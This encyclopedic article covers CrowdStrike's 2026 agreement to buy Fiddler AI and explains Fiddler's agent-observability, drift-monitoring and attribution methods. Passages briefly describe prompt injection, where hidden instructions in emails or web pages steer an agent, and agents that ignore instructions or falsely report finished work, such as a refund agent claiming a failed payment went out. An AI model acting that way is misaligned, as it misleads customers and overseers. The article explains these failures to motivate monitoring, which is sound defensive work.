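# CrowdStrike's November 2026 agreement to acquire Fiddler AI

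## The agreement and the two companies

On 3 November 2026 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI, a startup in Palo Alto, California, whose software monitors machine-learning models and AI agents. CrowdStrike plans to sell the technology as Falcon Observe, a new part of its Falcon security platform. It announced the agreement at Fal.Con Europe, its conference in Barcelona, along with a second agreement to buy Dreadnode, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price of either company. The Wall Street Journal put the total at $495 million, including about $400 million for Fiddler. As of 17 November the purchase was still pending.

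### CrowdStrike and Falcon

CrowdStrike, based in Austin, Texas, built its business on protecting endpoints, the computers and servers on which security software runs. Its Falcon platform uses a small program on each endpoint to record which programs start, which files they change, and which network addresses they contact. The record goes to CrowdStrike's cloud service, where other software looks for patterns typical of an attack. If that software finds one, Falcon can stop the program responsible or cut the machine off from the network.

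CrowdStrike describes Falcon as having a "single lightweight-agent architecture". The "agent" in that phrase is the small program on the endpoint, more clearly called a "sensor", and is unrelated to AI agents. Security companies used the word in this sense long before language models existed.

Endpoint records can miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the intruder looks much like the employee who owns it. They also don't cover company data on rented cloud servers that no employee's laptop touches. CrowdStrike therefore sells Falcon as a set of modules that share data and cover cloud workloads, user identities and stored data as well as endpoints. A platform that holds all these records can connect an odd login with an odd program, even though each may look harmless on its own.

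CrowdStrike had begun extending Falcon to AI before it agreed to buy Fiddler. When it agreed to buy Pangea, another security startup, it said Pangea's software would inspect prompts, responses and agent activity for sensitive data and malicious instructions. On 1 September 2026 it introduced Falcon Guardian, which helps security teams find the AI agents in their organisation, watch them as they run and limit what they can reach, according to EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026).

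CrowdStrike is much larger than Fiddler. On 31 October 2026, it had $5.37 billion in cash, and its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its subscription contracts, was $6.26 billion, up 27% in a year. These figures come from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of a CrowdStrike securities filing.

### AI agents and Fiddler's software

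An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as calling tools or editing files, to complete a task. A language model alone only produces text, so developers make it an agent by running it in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to use one of them, such as a search of a customer database. The program runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit set by the developers.

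A single request to a company's AI agent can set off hundreds of operations, including document retrieval, model calls and actions in other business systems, according to the chipmaker AMD (EconoTimes, *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity*, 2026). The person who made the request normally sees only the final answer.

Fiddler's software records the operations an AI agent carries out during a task. It groups them by application and session, then by agent, and then into traces and spans. A trace is the ordered record of everything an agent did on one task, and a span is one step in it, such as a model call or a tool call. A developer who finds a bad answer can open the trace and look for the step where the work went wrong. The software works with several common toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK.

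Fiddler's software is used both before and after AI agents are deployed. It also includes guardrail models, classifiers that check prompts and responses while an application runs and can block them. News reports differ on when the software is useful. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, presented it mainly as a platform on which developers test agents before launch, trying different models and settings to find the least risky combination. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, wrote that it works after deployment, but listed evaluation before production as the first thing it does. CrowdStrike's one-line description of Falcon Observe also covers both stages, listing evaluation before deployment and then observation in production.

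### How observability differs from security

Observability is the ability to work out what a running system did, and why, from the data it emits. Engineers took the word from control theory, where a system is observable if its outputs are enough to reconstruct its internal state. Software companies use it more loosely to mean logs, measurements and traces good enough to diagnose a fault.

Security tools mostly address a different problem, which is unauthorized activity by people or software. They check credentials, compare activity with known attacks and enforce access rules. But as Otto put it, an AI agent with valid credentials and approved tools can still make bad decisions, ignore instructions or claim to have completed work it never did.

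Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer asks for money back after 45 days. The current policy allows refunds within 30 days, but the agent retrieves last year's policy, which allowed 60, and pays. The agent broke no security rule, because it used its own key to call a payment tool it had permission to call. The servers also ran normally. EconoTimes gives nearly the same example, in which infrastructure checks look normal while an agent uses an incorrect document. To find the error, someone needs a record of which document the agent retrieved and what it did next.

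Now suppose the refund is valid but the payment tool returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. Again there is no intruder and no forbidden action. This failure is easier to catch by ordinary means, because the retailer's accounts will show that no payment went out, and a routine comparison of messages with payments would reveal the mismatch. Older tools can often show that an outcome is wrong when another system holds the correct answer, but they are much weaker at showing which step caused it. In the case of the outdated policy, the accounts would not reveal the error, because they would show an ordinary refund.

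CrowdStrike has made a similar point about its own field. Its chief product officer, AJ Shipley, said of agents that behave abnormally without breaking a rule, "Policy and log-based tools will miss this because there's no violation to catch" (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). Shipley was introducing a separate Falcon feature that learns each agent's normal behaviour and reports departures from it. That approach would catch a refund agent that suddenly began to export customer records, but probably not one that had consulted the wrong policy since its first day, because the mistake would be part of its normal behaviour. Catching that mistake requires someone to judge the content of the agent's work as well as its pattern.

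Security and observability overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them with its own valid credentials. This is an attack, but the clearest evidence of it may be in the trace, where an investigator can see the agent read the planted text and then change its behavior. Krishna Gade, Fiddler's co-founder and chief executive, spoke of a time when "AI security and observability converge" in a statement that Deutscher quoted.

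CrowdStrike describes the purchase mainly in terms of record-keeping. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told the Barcelona audience to think of the product as "a flight recorder for every AI agent". The company's announcement, *CrowdStrike to Acquire Fiddler to Deliver Agent Observability for AI Trust*, opens by promising that businesses will be able to see what every agent did, understand why it acted and prove that it stayed within its task (CrowdStrike, 2026). The first is the easiest to deliver, because it requires only a complete log. Understanding why an agent acted depends on how well the log reflects the model's actual reasons, and proving that it stayed within its task depends on how precisely someone defined the task beforehand.

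### Date, terms and price

CrowdStrike appears to have announced the deals on Tuesday, 3 November 2026. Alspach, in the trade publication CRN, gives Tuesday for both the announcement and Kurtz's keynote, and dpa-AFX's *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (2026) also gives Tuesday. Targeted News Service's copy of the announcement is datelined "AUSTIN, Texas, Nov. 3". Only Otto, writing for the news site CyberScoop on 3 November, puts the announcement on "Monday", which would be 2 November and looks like a mistake.

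CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash, with the rest in its own stock. The stock vests, so recipients get it over time as they meet certain conditions. In startup acquisitions, the usual condition is that founders and employees stay with the buyer for a set period. Buyers have good reason to ask for this when a company's value lies largely in its engineers. CrowdStrike also planned to pay "predominantly in cash" in its earlier agreement to buy Seraphic, which makes security software for web browsers.

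CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay about $400 million for Fiddler, but the price is less certain than many headlines suggest. The figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which also reported a price of $95 million for Dreadnode. Otto, Alspach and Deutscher repeat both figures and credit the Journal, so they don't independently confirm them, and none explains how the newspaper obtained them. *CrowdStrike Is Spending $495 Million to Police AI Agents* (Ehsan, 2026) states the combined total as fact in its title but then calls the two deals "secret-priced".

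CrowdStrike does not appear to have given a price for Fiddler in its quarterly results, filed on 23 November. The summary by secwatch.observer lists revenue, cash and a much larger acquisition, but no Fiddler price. A fuller quarterly report normally follows, and companies often use it to describe deals they signed just after the quarter ended. CrowdStrike's quarter ended on 31 October, three days before the Fiddler announcement, so that report is a likely place for an official price, though CrowdStrike may decide that the deal is too small to need one.

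The Fiddler deal is small by CrowdStrike's standards. At the reported price of $400 million, Fiddler would cost about 7% of the cash that CrowdStrike held at the end of October. The reported total for both startups is only slightly more than the $474.4 million that CrowdStrike generated in the preceding three months as free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. The larger acquisition in the November filing was Zscaler, a cloud and network security company that CrowdStrike agreed to buy for stock worth about $43.9 billion, roughly 110 times the reported price of Fiddler. AP's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler in a $44 billion deal* (2026) described the combined company as a cybersecurity giant.

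### Status of the deal

CrowdStrike and Fiddler have signed a definitive agreement, which binds both companies. Ownership transfers at closing, after they meet the remaining conditions, which CrowdStrike has called customary. For an American purchase of this reported size, these conditions normally include a filing with the US antitrust authorities and a waiting period, typically of 30 days.

CrowdStrike expects to close the acquisition in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027 (1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027). It also expects to make Falcon Observe, a product based on the acquisition, generally available that quarter, less than three months after announcing the purchase. Under the usual antitrust rules, the two companies must operate separately until closing. If the first version arrives on schedule, it will therefore probably be close to Fiddler's existing software under a new name,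 with deeper connections to the rest of Falcon added later.

In the meantime, Fiddler has continued to do business under its own name. On 16 November, Fiddler and AMD announced a collaboration that pairs Fiddler's monitoring software with AMD's processors, though AMD did not name a customer or give a launch date. EconoTimes reported on the collaboration the next day and described the CrowdStrike purchase as proposed and not yet closed.

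By 23 November CrowdStrike had started to market Falcon Observe. The page on which CrowdStrike (2026) announced the Zscaler deal lists the product in the website's menu under "AI Observability", among products that customers can already buy. The listing does not show that the purchase of Fiddler AI was complete.

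## How Fiddler developed

Krishna Gade, Amit Paka and Manoj Cheenath founded Fiddler in October 2018 to help companies explain the predictions of their machine-learning models. The company later added monitoring for models in use, then tools for language-model applications, and by 2026 it was selling software to control AI agents. Fiddler's announcements are good evidence of when each product appeared but weaker evidence of what customers wanted, because the company wrote them to sell its products.

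### The founders

Gade and Paka had been classmates at the University of Minnesota, according to *AI Explains AI*, an article by Martin on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog. Gade later held senior engineering posts at Microsoft, Twitter, Pinterest and Facebook, according to a conference biography from O'Reilly (2019). Paka's profile on the recruitment site Wellfound lists Microsoft, PayPal and Samsung, along with two startups he founded and sold.

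The idea for the company came from Facebook, where in 2016 Gade led a team whose models chose which posts and ads people saw. Gade recalled in Fiddler AI's *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade* that when an executive asked why a particular ad had appeared, the team couldn't answer quickly enough. The team built tools to investigate such decisions, and Gade thought other companies would need them too. Paka had faced a similar problem at Samsung, where he worked on shopping apps that recommended products.

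Most accounts say Fiddler was founded in 2018. In *Fiddler Raises $32 Million in Series B Funding* (2021), Fiddler AI gave the month as October and named Cheenath, its chief architect, as the third founder. SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs raises $10.2M to develop its artificial intelligence engine* (2019) also gives October but mentions only Gade and Paka. The company introduced itself publicly, as Fiddler Labs, on 7 January 2019.

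### Explaining single predictions

In Fiddler's launch post, *Introducing Fiddler Labs!*, Gade wrote that businesses faced two obstacles: AI was expensive to build, and people didn't trust it. Large technology companies had built their own platforms for running models, such as Uber's Michelangelo, and Fiddler proposed a platform for everyone else. By September 2019 it had settled on a narrower first product, a program that customers could attach to models they had already built.

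These were predictive models, which turn input data into a score or category, such as a credit-risk score. Gade wrote that many companies had chosen not to deploy AI because they couldn't explain its output. In a hypothetical example from Fiddler AI, a customer over 65 asks a bank for a higher credit limit. The model returns a low score, and the bank's employee can't say why. An explanation would show that the model treated the customer as an outlier because its training data covered only people aged 20 to 60.

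Fiddler's software produced such explanations by changing the inputs, such as the applicant's salary, and recording how the prediction changed. It used many such tests to calculate attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to the output. In *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup*, Vanian (2021) reported that Gade conceded explanation was still often difficult. For instance, a company that had removed race from its data to protect privacy would struggle to test whether its model worked worse for people of colour. Vanian also noted that IBM, Microsoft and Google sold similar tools and had more customers.

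### Monitoring models in use

On 16 July 2020 Fiddler added continuous monitoring, because a model that a bank has examined and approved can still go wrong later when the data it receives changes. Fiddler AI's *Announcing Fiddler’s Latest Suite of ML Monitoring Capabilities Powered by AI Explainability* describes several problems behind the release, including drift and broken data feeds. Drift is a change in a model's inputs or outputs from a reference period. Broken feeds could leave values missing or put text where the model needed a number.

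Slow feedback made both problems worse. A lender may not learn for months that a borrower has defaulted, so it can't check last week's predictions against what happened. Fiddler's software instead monitored the model's inputs and scores and sent an alert when they changed. The pandemic had made the need for this monitoring more obvious, because people had abruptly changed how they shopped and worked, and many models had become less accurate.

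Large customers also had too many models to check by hand. Gade told AIwire, in *Fiddler AI Gets $32M in Series B Funding* (2021), that a company whose models grew from dozens to thousands would struggle to know which were working. In June 2021 Fiddler made its combined explanation and monitoring platform generally available under the name Model Performance Management.

The next major release, on 28 July 2022, extended drift monitoring to models that process text or images. It also addressed the difficulty of monitoring rare events such as fraud, which customers had raised, according to Fiddler AI's *Announcing the New Fiddler*. If fraud rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of transactions, it has tripled, but an ordinary drift measure may miss the change because the overall mix of transactions has barely moved. Fiddler let customers give the rare cases more weight.

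### Language-model applications

Language models created a different problem, because their output is text and there may be no single correct answer to compare it with. The text can also be false or abusive, or reveal private information. On 23 May 2023, Fiddler released its first tool designed for language models, Fiddler Auditor, a free program for testing a model before launch. It rewords a prompt in several ways and checks whether the answers remain acceptable. In a demonstration in Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Introduces End-to-End Workflow for Robust Generative AI*, an OpenAI model gave the desired answer to only one of five rewordings. Fiddler chose the example, so it does not show how common the fault was.

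On 7 November 2023 Fiddler added monitoring of live applications for hallucinations, toxic language and personal data. Customers could also define their own measures. Fiddler AI's *Monitor and Analyze LLM Hallucinations, Safety, and PII with Fiddler LLM Observability* describes an unnamed customer that wanted to know what its new chatbot really cost. The customer combined the price of each call to OpenAI with a count of the answers that users had rejected.

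Fiddler launched its guardrails on 22 January 2025 to stop harmful answers before users read them, because monitoring often detected them only afterwards. The guardrails grew out of the Trust Service, a set of scoring models that Fiddler introduced in 2024, according to Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Guardrails*. Fiddler now calls the models behind the guardrails Centor.

### AI agents and the "neutral" control plane

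Fiddler released its full product for AI agents on 15 October 2025, after opening a waiting list that summer. Fiddler said developers were testing agents with one set of tools and monitoring them in production with another, so failures in production rarely led to better tests. Fiddler AI's *From Evaluations to Production* describes a single workflow in which developers can turn the record of a failure into a new test case.

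Three months later, on 27 January 2026, the company announced a larger ambition in *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane* (2026): to become "the neutral control plane for compound AI systems". A compound AI system combines models with tools and data sources. "Control plane" is a term from computer networking, where the data plane carries traffic and the control plane determines where it may go. Fiddler's version would be a layer above a company's agents that determined which of their actions could proceed.

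Gade and Paka set out the reasoning in Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Series C*. A company can have a perfect record of what its agent did, they argued, and still find that the agent leaked data or ran up an enormous bill. They described four kinds of control:

- **Causal control** means being able to reconstruct the chain of decisions and calls that led to a result.
- **Policy control** applies rules while the agent is working, for example by blocking a tool call or sending a risky action for another check.
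- **Measurement control** keeps the scoring of agents reliable. Many companies use a language model as the judge, and such judges can be biased or inconsistent.
- **Economic control** limits spending, since an agent can keep retrying a task or calling other models.

If a refund agent consulted last year's policy, causal control would show after the payment that the agent had used an outdated document. Policy control could stop the payment, but only if someone had already written a rule for it, such as a check on the document's date.

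Fiddler did not define "neutral" in either document, but it most likely meant that the control plane would work with any model provider, cloud service or agent toolkit, so a company using several could keep one set of records and rules. Gade and Paka wrote of a common vocabulary for agent behaviour "across frameworks and vendors". Fiddler promised "a neutral system of record" in the subtitle of the press release, as published by CIO Influence in *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane*.

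Fiddler's promise of neutrality between vendors was limited. The company also advertised its own scoring models as an advantage over platforms that relied on outside ones, so it would supply both the record of an agent's work and the models that scored it. Its neutrality also depended partly on its independence from the larger companies whose products it monitored, and the sale to CrowdStrike would end that independence.

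In January, parts of the control plane were still only planned. Fiddler wrote in a press release that it "will deliver" the main functions, but in the same release Timothy Murphy of RPS Ventures, which led the round, said Fiddler had already delivered "a true control plane".

Fiddler soon extended the plan to coding agents, which write and run software for developers. On 10 April 2026 it announced that it had bought Lumeus, which enforced security rules on these agents inside developers' tools. Security chiefs had been asking both companies how many coding agents their organisations had, whether the agents ran on endpoints or in the cloud, and what rules applied to them, according to Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Acquires Lumeus to Extend the AI Control Plane to Coding Agents*. Fiddler could see agents in production, while Lumeus could enforce rules only during development. On 23 June Fiddler announced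 a control plane for coding agents. It attaches to a customer's existing gateway, the system through which an organisation routes its requests to AI models.

### Funding and claimed growth

Fiddler raised money in five main rounds.

| Date announced | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Seed | $3 million to $4 million | Unclear; Lightspeed took part |
| 24 September 2019 | Series A | $10.2 million | Lightspeed and Lux Capital |
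| 17 June 2021 | Series B | $32 million | Insight Partners |
| 12 December 2024 | Series B extension | $18.6 million | None named |
| 27 January 2026 | Series C | $30 million | RPS Ventures |

The size of the seed round is less certain than those of the later rounds. The venture capital firm Lightspeed confirmed in *Fiddler Labs and the Future of AI* (2019) that it had invested, but gave no amount. A YesPress profile of Gade puts the round at $3 million. Fiddler later gave a total of $14.2 million for the seed round and Series A, which implies $4 million for the seed. That later account lists Lockheed Martin and Amazon's Alexa Fund among the early investors, but the 2019 Series A announcement does not, so the extra $1 million may have arrived after the announcement.

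Fiddler said the Series C brought its total funding to $100 million, but the rounds in the table add up to slightly less than $95 million. In 2023, Fiddler also announced investments from the venture arms of Alteryx, Mozilla and Dentsu, which may account for much of the difference.

With the Series C, Fiddler also claimed that its revenue had grown "more than 4x in the last 18 months", a rate of about 2.5 times a year. It gave neither a starting figure nor a current one, so the claim doesn't show how large its revenue was.

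### Confirmed customers

Fiddler has named many customers, but few have confirmed in their own words that they use the product. Two that have are Brex, a financial technology company, and Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. Brex's head of data science, Hoda Eydgahi, said in Fiddler's 2021 funding announcement that Brex was expanding its models across different business units and needed to validate and monitor them. Nielsen's chief executive, Karthik Rao, said in January 2026 that Nielsen used Fiddler to monitor, protect and govern both agents and predictive models. Both statements come from Fiddler's press releases, so they are good evidence that the companies used the product but not of how well it worked.

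The US Navy is the best-documented customer. Its underwater drones look for mines using models that recognise objects in sensor images. These models become less reliable when the seabed or the mines change. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military, chose Fiddler and four other companies for Project AMMO, which aimed to build a system for updating the models faster. Fiddler supplied software that detected drift in the images and helped engineers see why a model had classified an object as it did, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*.

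Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes the project's main result as achieved "with Help From Fiddler". The 97% figure comes from an exercise in autumn 2023, in which the time needed to update a model fell from six months to a few days, as reported in Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. It covers the whole system, to which all five companies contributed, so it doesn't isolate Fiddler's part. It also measures how quickly the Navy could update its models rather than how accurately the updated models found mines.

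The project continued with a $16.5 million award in 2025. Fiddler announced that the Pentagon had selected it for the award, but according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), the contract went to Domino Data Lab, another of the five companies, with Fiddler as one of its partners. The award covered Domino and its partners, so Fiddler's share would have been less than $16.5 million.

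## How Fiddler monitors predictive models

Fiddler's software looks for drift in a predictive model by comparing its recent inputs and outputs with a reference dataset. The software needs only a record of the model's inputs and outputs to do this, but it also has to run the model again to explain a particular score.

### From predictions to alerts

The customer first uploads a reference dataset, which Fiddler calls a baseline. According to Fiddler's *Baseline*, this is most often the model's training data, and a customer can define several baselines for one model. The choice of baseline affects what counts as a change. A retailer that compares December's orders with a full year of data will see a large shift every Christmas, while a comparison with the previous December would show only what had changed since then.

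The customer then sends Fiddler a record of each prediction. For a loan model, the record might contain the applicant's income, debts and age, along with the score. If the customer later learns whether the borrower repaid, it can add that outcome.

Fiddler sorts the values in each column into bins. By default, it divides a numerical column into ten bins of equal width between the lowest and highest values. This works badly when a few values are extreme. If the highest income in the data is $2 million, each bin is about $200,000 wide, and nearly every applicant falls into the first one. Typical incomes could drop from $60,000 to $40,000 and the number of applicants in each bin would barely change. In May 2026 Fiddler began letting customers set their own boundaries, with up to 15 bins, according to Fiddler's *Product Releases* (2026). Customers can't change the bins of models with more than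 10 million records, so they need to set suitable boundaries early for their busiest models.

For each period, the software compares the share of records in each bin with the share in the reference data and reduces the difference to one number. If that number passes a threshold, Fiddler sends an alert by email, to another program, or through PagerDuty, a service that contacts the engineer on duty. Fiddler advises customers to run the monitoring without alerts at first, so they can learn how much variation is normal before choosing thresholds.

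An engineer who receives an alert can open the chart and see which inputs have drifted. Fiddler separately counts missing values, values of the wrong type and values outside the expected range. These counts help the engineer tell a broken data feed from a real change in the customers. If a supplier starts sending incomes in thousands of dollars, an applicant who earns $60,000 appears to earn $60, and the range check will probably catch the error.

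Fiddler also ranks inputs by multiplying each one's drift by its importance to the model. An input with drift of 0.3 and importance of 0.1 scores 0.03, so it ranks below an input with drift of 0.1 and importance of 0.5, which scores 0.05. The customer has to supply the importance values. The ranking, which Fiddler calls a heuristic, can help users decide which inputs to check first but doesn't establish what caused the change.

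Alerts can also fail because of software bugs. In late 2026 Fiddler fixed a bug in its new interface that had saved the wrong identifier for PagerDuty services from release 26.17 to release 26.30. Alert rules that relied on a service chosen in that interface had never paged anyone, although the screen showed the service as selected, according to Fiddler's *Product Releases*.

### The two drift measures

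Fiddler's documentation lists two measures for comparing distributions, the population stability index (PSI) and the Jensen–Shannon distance. Financial companies commonly use PSI, according to Fiddler's *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)*. If p is a bin's share of the reference data and q is its share of the current data, the index is:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The symbol Σ means that the software calculates the expression for every bin and adds the results. A bin whose share has not changed adds zero, while one whose share has risen or fallen adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign.

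Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three income bins, and the share of high earners doubles.

| Income | Reference share (p) | Current share (q) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |

The index is about 0.24. Under the common cut-offs in Oracle's *View Data Monitor Results*, a value from 0.1 to 0.2 is a moderate change and 0.2 or more is a significant one, so the lender's applicants have changed significantly. The low and high bins both moved by 20 percentage points, but the high bin contributes more to the index because its share doubled.

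PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset, so Fiddler adds one record to every bin before calculating it. In the example, this would lower the index from 0.241 to 0.227 if each dataset had 100 records, and would barely change it if each had 10,000.

The Jensen–Shannon measure avoids the problem of empty bins by comparing both distributions with their average. In the example, the average shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Writing P for the reference distribution, Q for the current one and M for their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

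JS = ½ Σ p × ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q × ln(q / m)

Here m is a bin's share in M. The first sum is 0.0305 and the second is 0.0288, so the divergence is about 0.030. Fiddler reports the distance, which is the square root of the divergence, about 0.17 in this case.

The right threshold for this measure depends on the base of the logarithm. Fiddler's *ML Metrics Reference* gives the range of the distance as 0 to 1. The distance can reach 1 with base-2 logarithms, but only about 0.83 with natural logarithms. The example's distance would be 0.21 in base 2, so a threshold of 0.2 would produce an alert with base-2 logarithms but not with natural ones. Customers who copy a threshold from another product should check how that product calculates the distance.

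Fiddler lets customers give rare cases more weight because these measures barely change when rare cases become more or less common. If fraud triples from 0.1% to 0.3% of transactions, PSI is only about 0.002, far below the usual cut-offs.

### Text, images and combinations of inputs

Fiddler needs embeddings to monitor text and images, which have no natural position on a numerical scale. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Customers can supply their own embeddings, or Fiddler can generate them for text.

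The software then groups the embeddings of the reference data into clusters using the standard k-means method. K-means starts with a set number of cluster centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. A shop's customer messages might form clusters about deliveries, refunds and passwords. Fiddler assigns new messages to these clusters and calculates drift from the change in each cluster's share of messages and the distances between the cluster centres. If refund messages rise from 20% to 40% of messages, the drift measure rises much as it did for high earners.

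Fiddler's *Vector Monitoring* recommends starting with three to eight clusters. So few clusters can reveal a new topic or a surge in blurred images, but small changes within a cluster are harder to see. For example, if customers who once asked how to get a refund begin to complain that refunds never arrive, their messages may stay in the same cluster. Fiddler warns that clustering may miss subtle changes that affect a model's performance, and that the clusters may be hard to interpret.

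Customers can also group several numerical columns and monitor them together, which can reveal changes that don't show up in any single column. Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to be young with low incomes and half older with high incomes. If the young applicants now have the high incomes and the older ones the low incomes, the age and income columns each have the same distribution as before, and the change can only be detected by measuring both columns together.

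### Attributing a score to its inputs

After learning that a model's scores have changed, an engineer often asks why a particular applicant received their score. Fiddler's main methods divide the difference between that score and a reference score among the model's inputs. They use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here, the inputs are the players and the model's score is the payoff.

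For example, a loan model with two inputs, the applicant's income and debt, might give a score of 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone, and 0.8 with both. Income adds 0.3 to the score if it comes before debt and 0.5 if it comes after, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
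| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income alone would raise the model's output by 0.3, and debt alone would raise it by 0.1. Together they raise it from 0.2 to 0.8, a rise of 0.6. The extra 0.2 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley value divides it equally, so income contributes 0.4 and debt 0.2.

For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

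φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a group of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The second bracket is how much adding i to the group changes the score. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. The sum covers every such group.

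The number of groups doubles with each extra input. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups, so software normally estimates the values from a sample. Fiddler offers a widely used method called SHAP and its own version, Fiddler SHAP, which it recommends for most purposes. Both can explain almost any model, because they only need to submit inputs and read the scores.

Fiddler also offers integrated gradients for models such as neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input to the real one. At each point it measures how steeply the score changes with each input, then adds up these slopes to get the attributions. The amount of computation grows much more slowly with the number of inputs, so the method suits images and text. It doesn't suit decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and have no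 useful slope.

### How the comparison changes the explanation

A real model needs a value for every input, so it couldn't simply leave out the applicant's debt in the loan example. The software has to substitute another value, usually from a reference dataset. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) showed that this substitution can change the explanation completely. Merrick and Taly both worked at Fiddler at the time.

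In a hypothetical example, a removal company uses a model to recommend job applicants. Of the applicants, 10% are women, none of whom lift well, 40% are men who don't lift well, and 50% are men who do. The example tests two simple rules, one that recommends all men and one that recommends only men who lift well. The score to be explained belongs to a man who lifts well, and both rules give him the top score of 1.

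| Substitute values | Men only: sex | Men only: lifting | Men who lift: sex | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From applicants who share the known inputs (SHAP as first defined) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| From all applicants (Kernel SHAP) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Every possible value equally often (IME) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In the first row, the method gives lifting half the credit, even though the rule doesn't use it. This happens because every applicant in the data who lifts well is a man, so lifting well also indicates sex. Someone checking the model for discrimination would wrongly conclude that it gave lifting and sex equal weight.

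The other two methods give lifting no credit under the men-only rule, but they give sex different amounts of credit. Only 10% of real applicants are women, so a substitute drawn from the real data rarely changes the outcome. If the method draws men and women equally often, the substitute changes the outcome half the time. Both figures are correct, because each measures the effect of sex against a different mix of men and women.

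Fiddler's SHAP methods use the kernel version, so they should not give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. Kernel SHAP can give different attributions to features that a model treats identically, although Fiddler's documentation says that features with an identical effect receive the same attribution. The rule for men who lift treats sex and lifting identically, but Kernel SHAP gave sex 0.05 and lifting 0.45 because most of the applicants in the data are men.

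Merrick and Taly found similar effects in models trained on real data. One predicted whether Lending Club borrowers would default. It gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, high enough for rejection. In a comparison with all applicants, this applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio appeared to contribute nothing to that risk, but in a comparison with only accepted applicants, they added 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons, but an applicant who saw only the first explanation would have thought that the other three factors were irrelevant.

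An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, even though it was the largest factor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

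To address these problems, the two researchers proposed that users choose the comparison deliberately, for example by asking why the model rejected this applicant when it accepted those others. They proved that, for methods such as Kernel SHAP, an attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against each of its members. Software can therefore calculate a margin of error for the average from the spread of the individual results. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the attribution to the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

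Fiddler SHAP follows this approach. It compares a case with many reference cases, calculates confidence intervals, and can look for clusters of similar explanations. The research is good evidence that the choice of reference cases can change an explanation. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because its case studies explained only one prediction from each of three models, each with five inputs.

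### False alarms and missed failures

A drift alert shows that the data has changed, but the model may still be accurate. If a lender starts advertising to students, its applicants will be younger on average, and Fiddler will report drift in the age column. The model may score these applicants as accurately as before if its training data included enough young borrowers.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a recession begins and people with the same incomes and debts as last year start to default more often. Until their finances change, the model receives similar inputs and returns similar scores, so neither drift measure changes. The model's predictions are wrong because the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed, which engineers call concept drift. The lender can confirm this only by comparing the predictions with whether borrowers defaulted.

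Those outcomes arrive late, and some never arrive. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so even its final accuracy figures cover only the people it accepted. If the model wrongly rejects a new group of applicants, the drift chart may be the only sign that something has changed, but it can't show that the rejections were mistakes.

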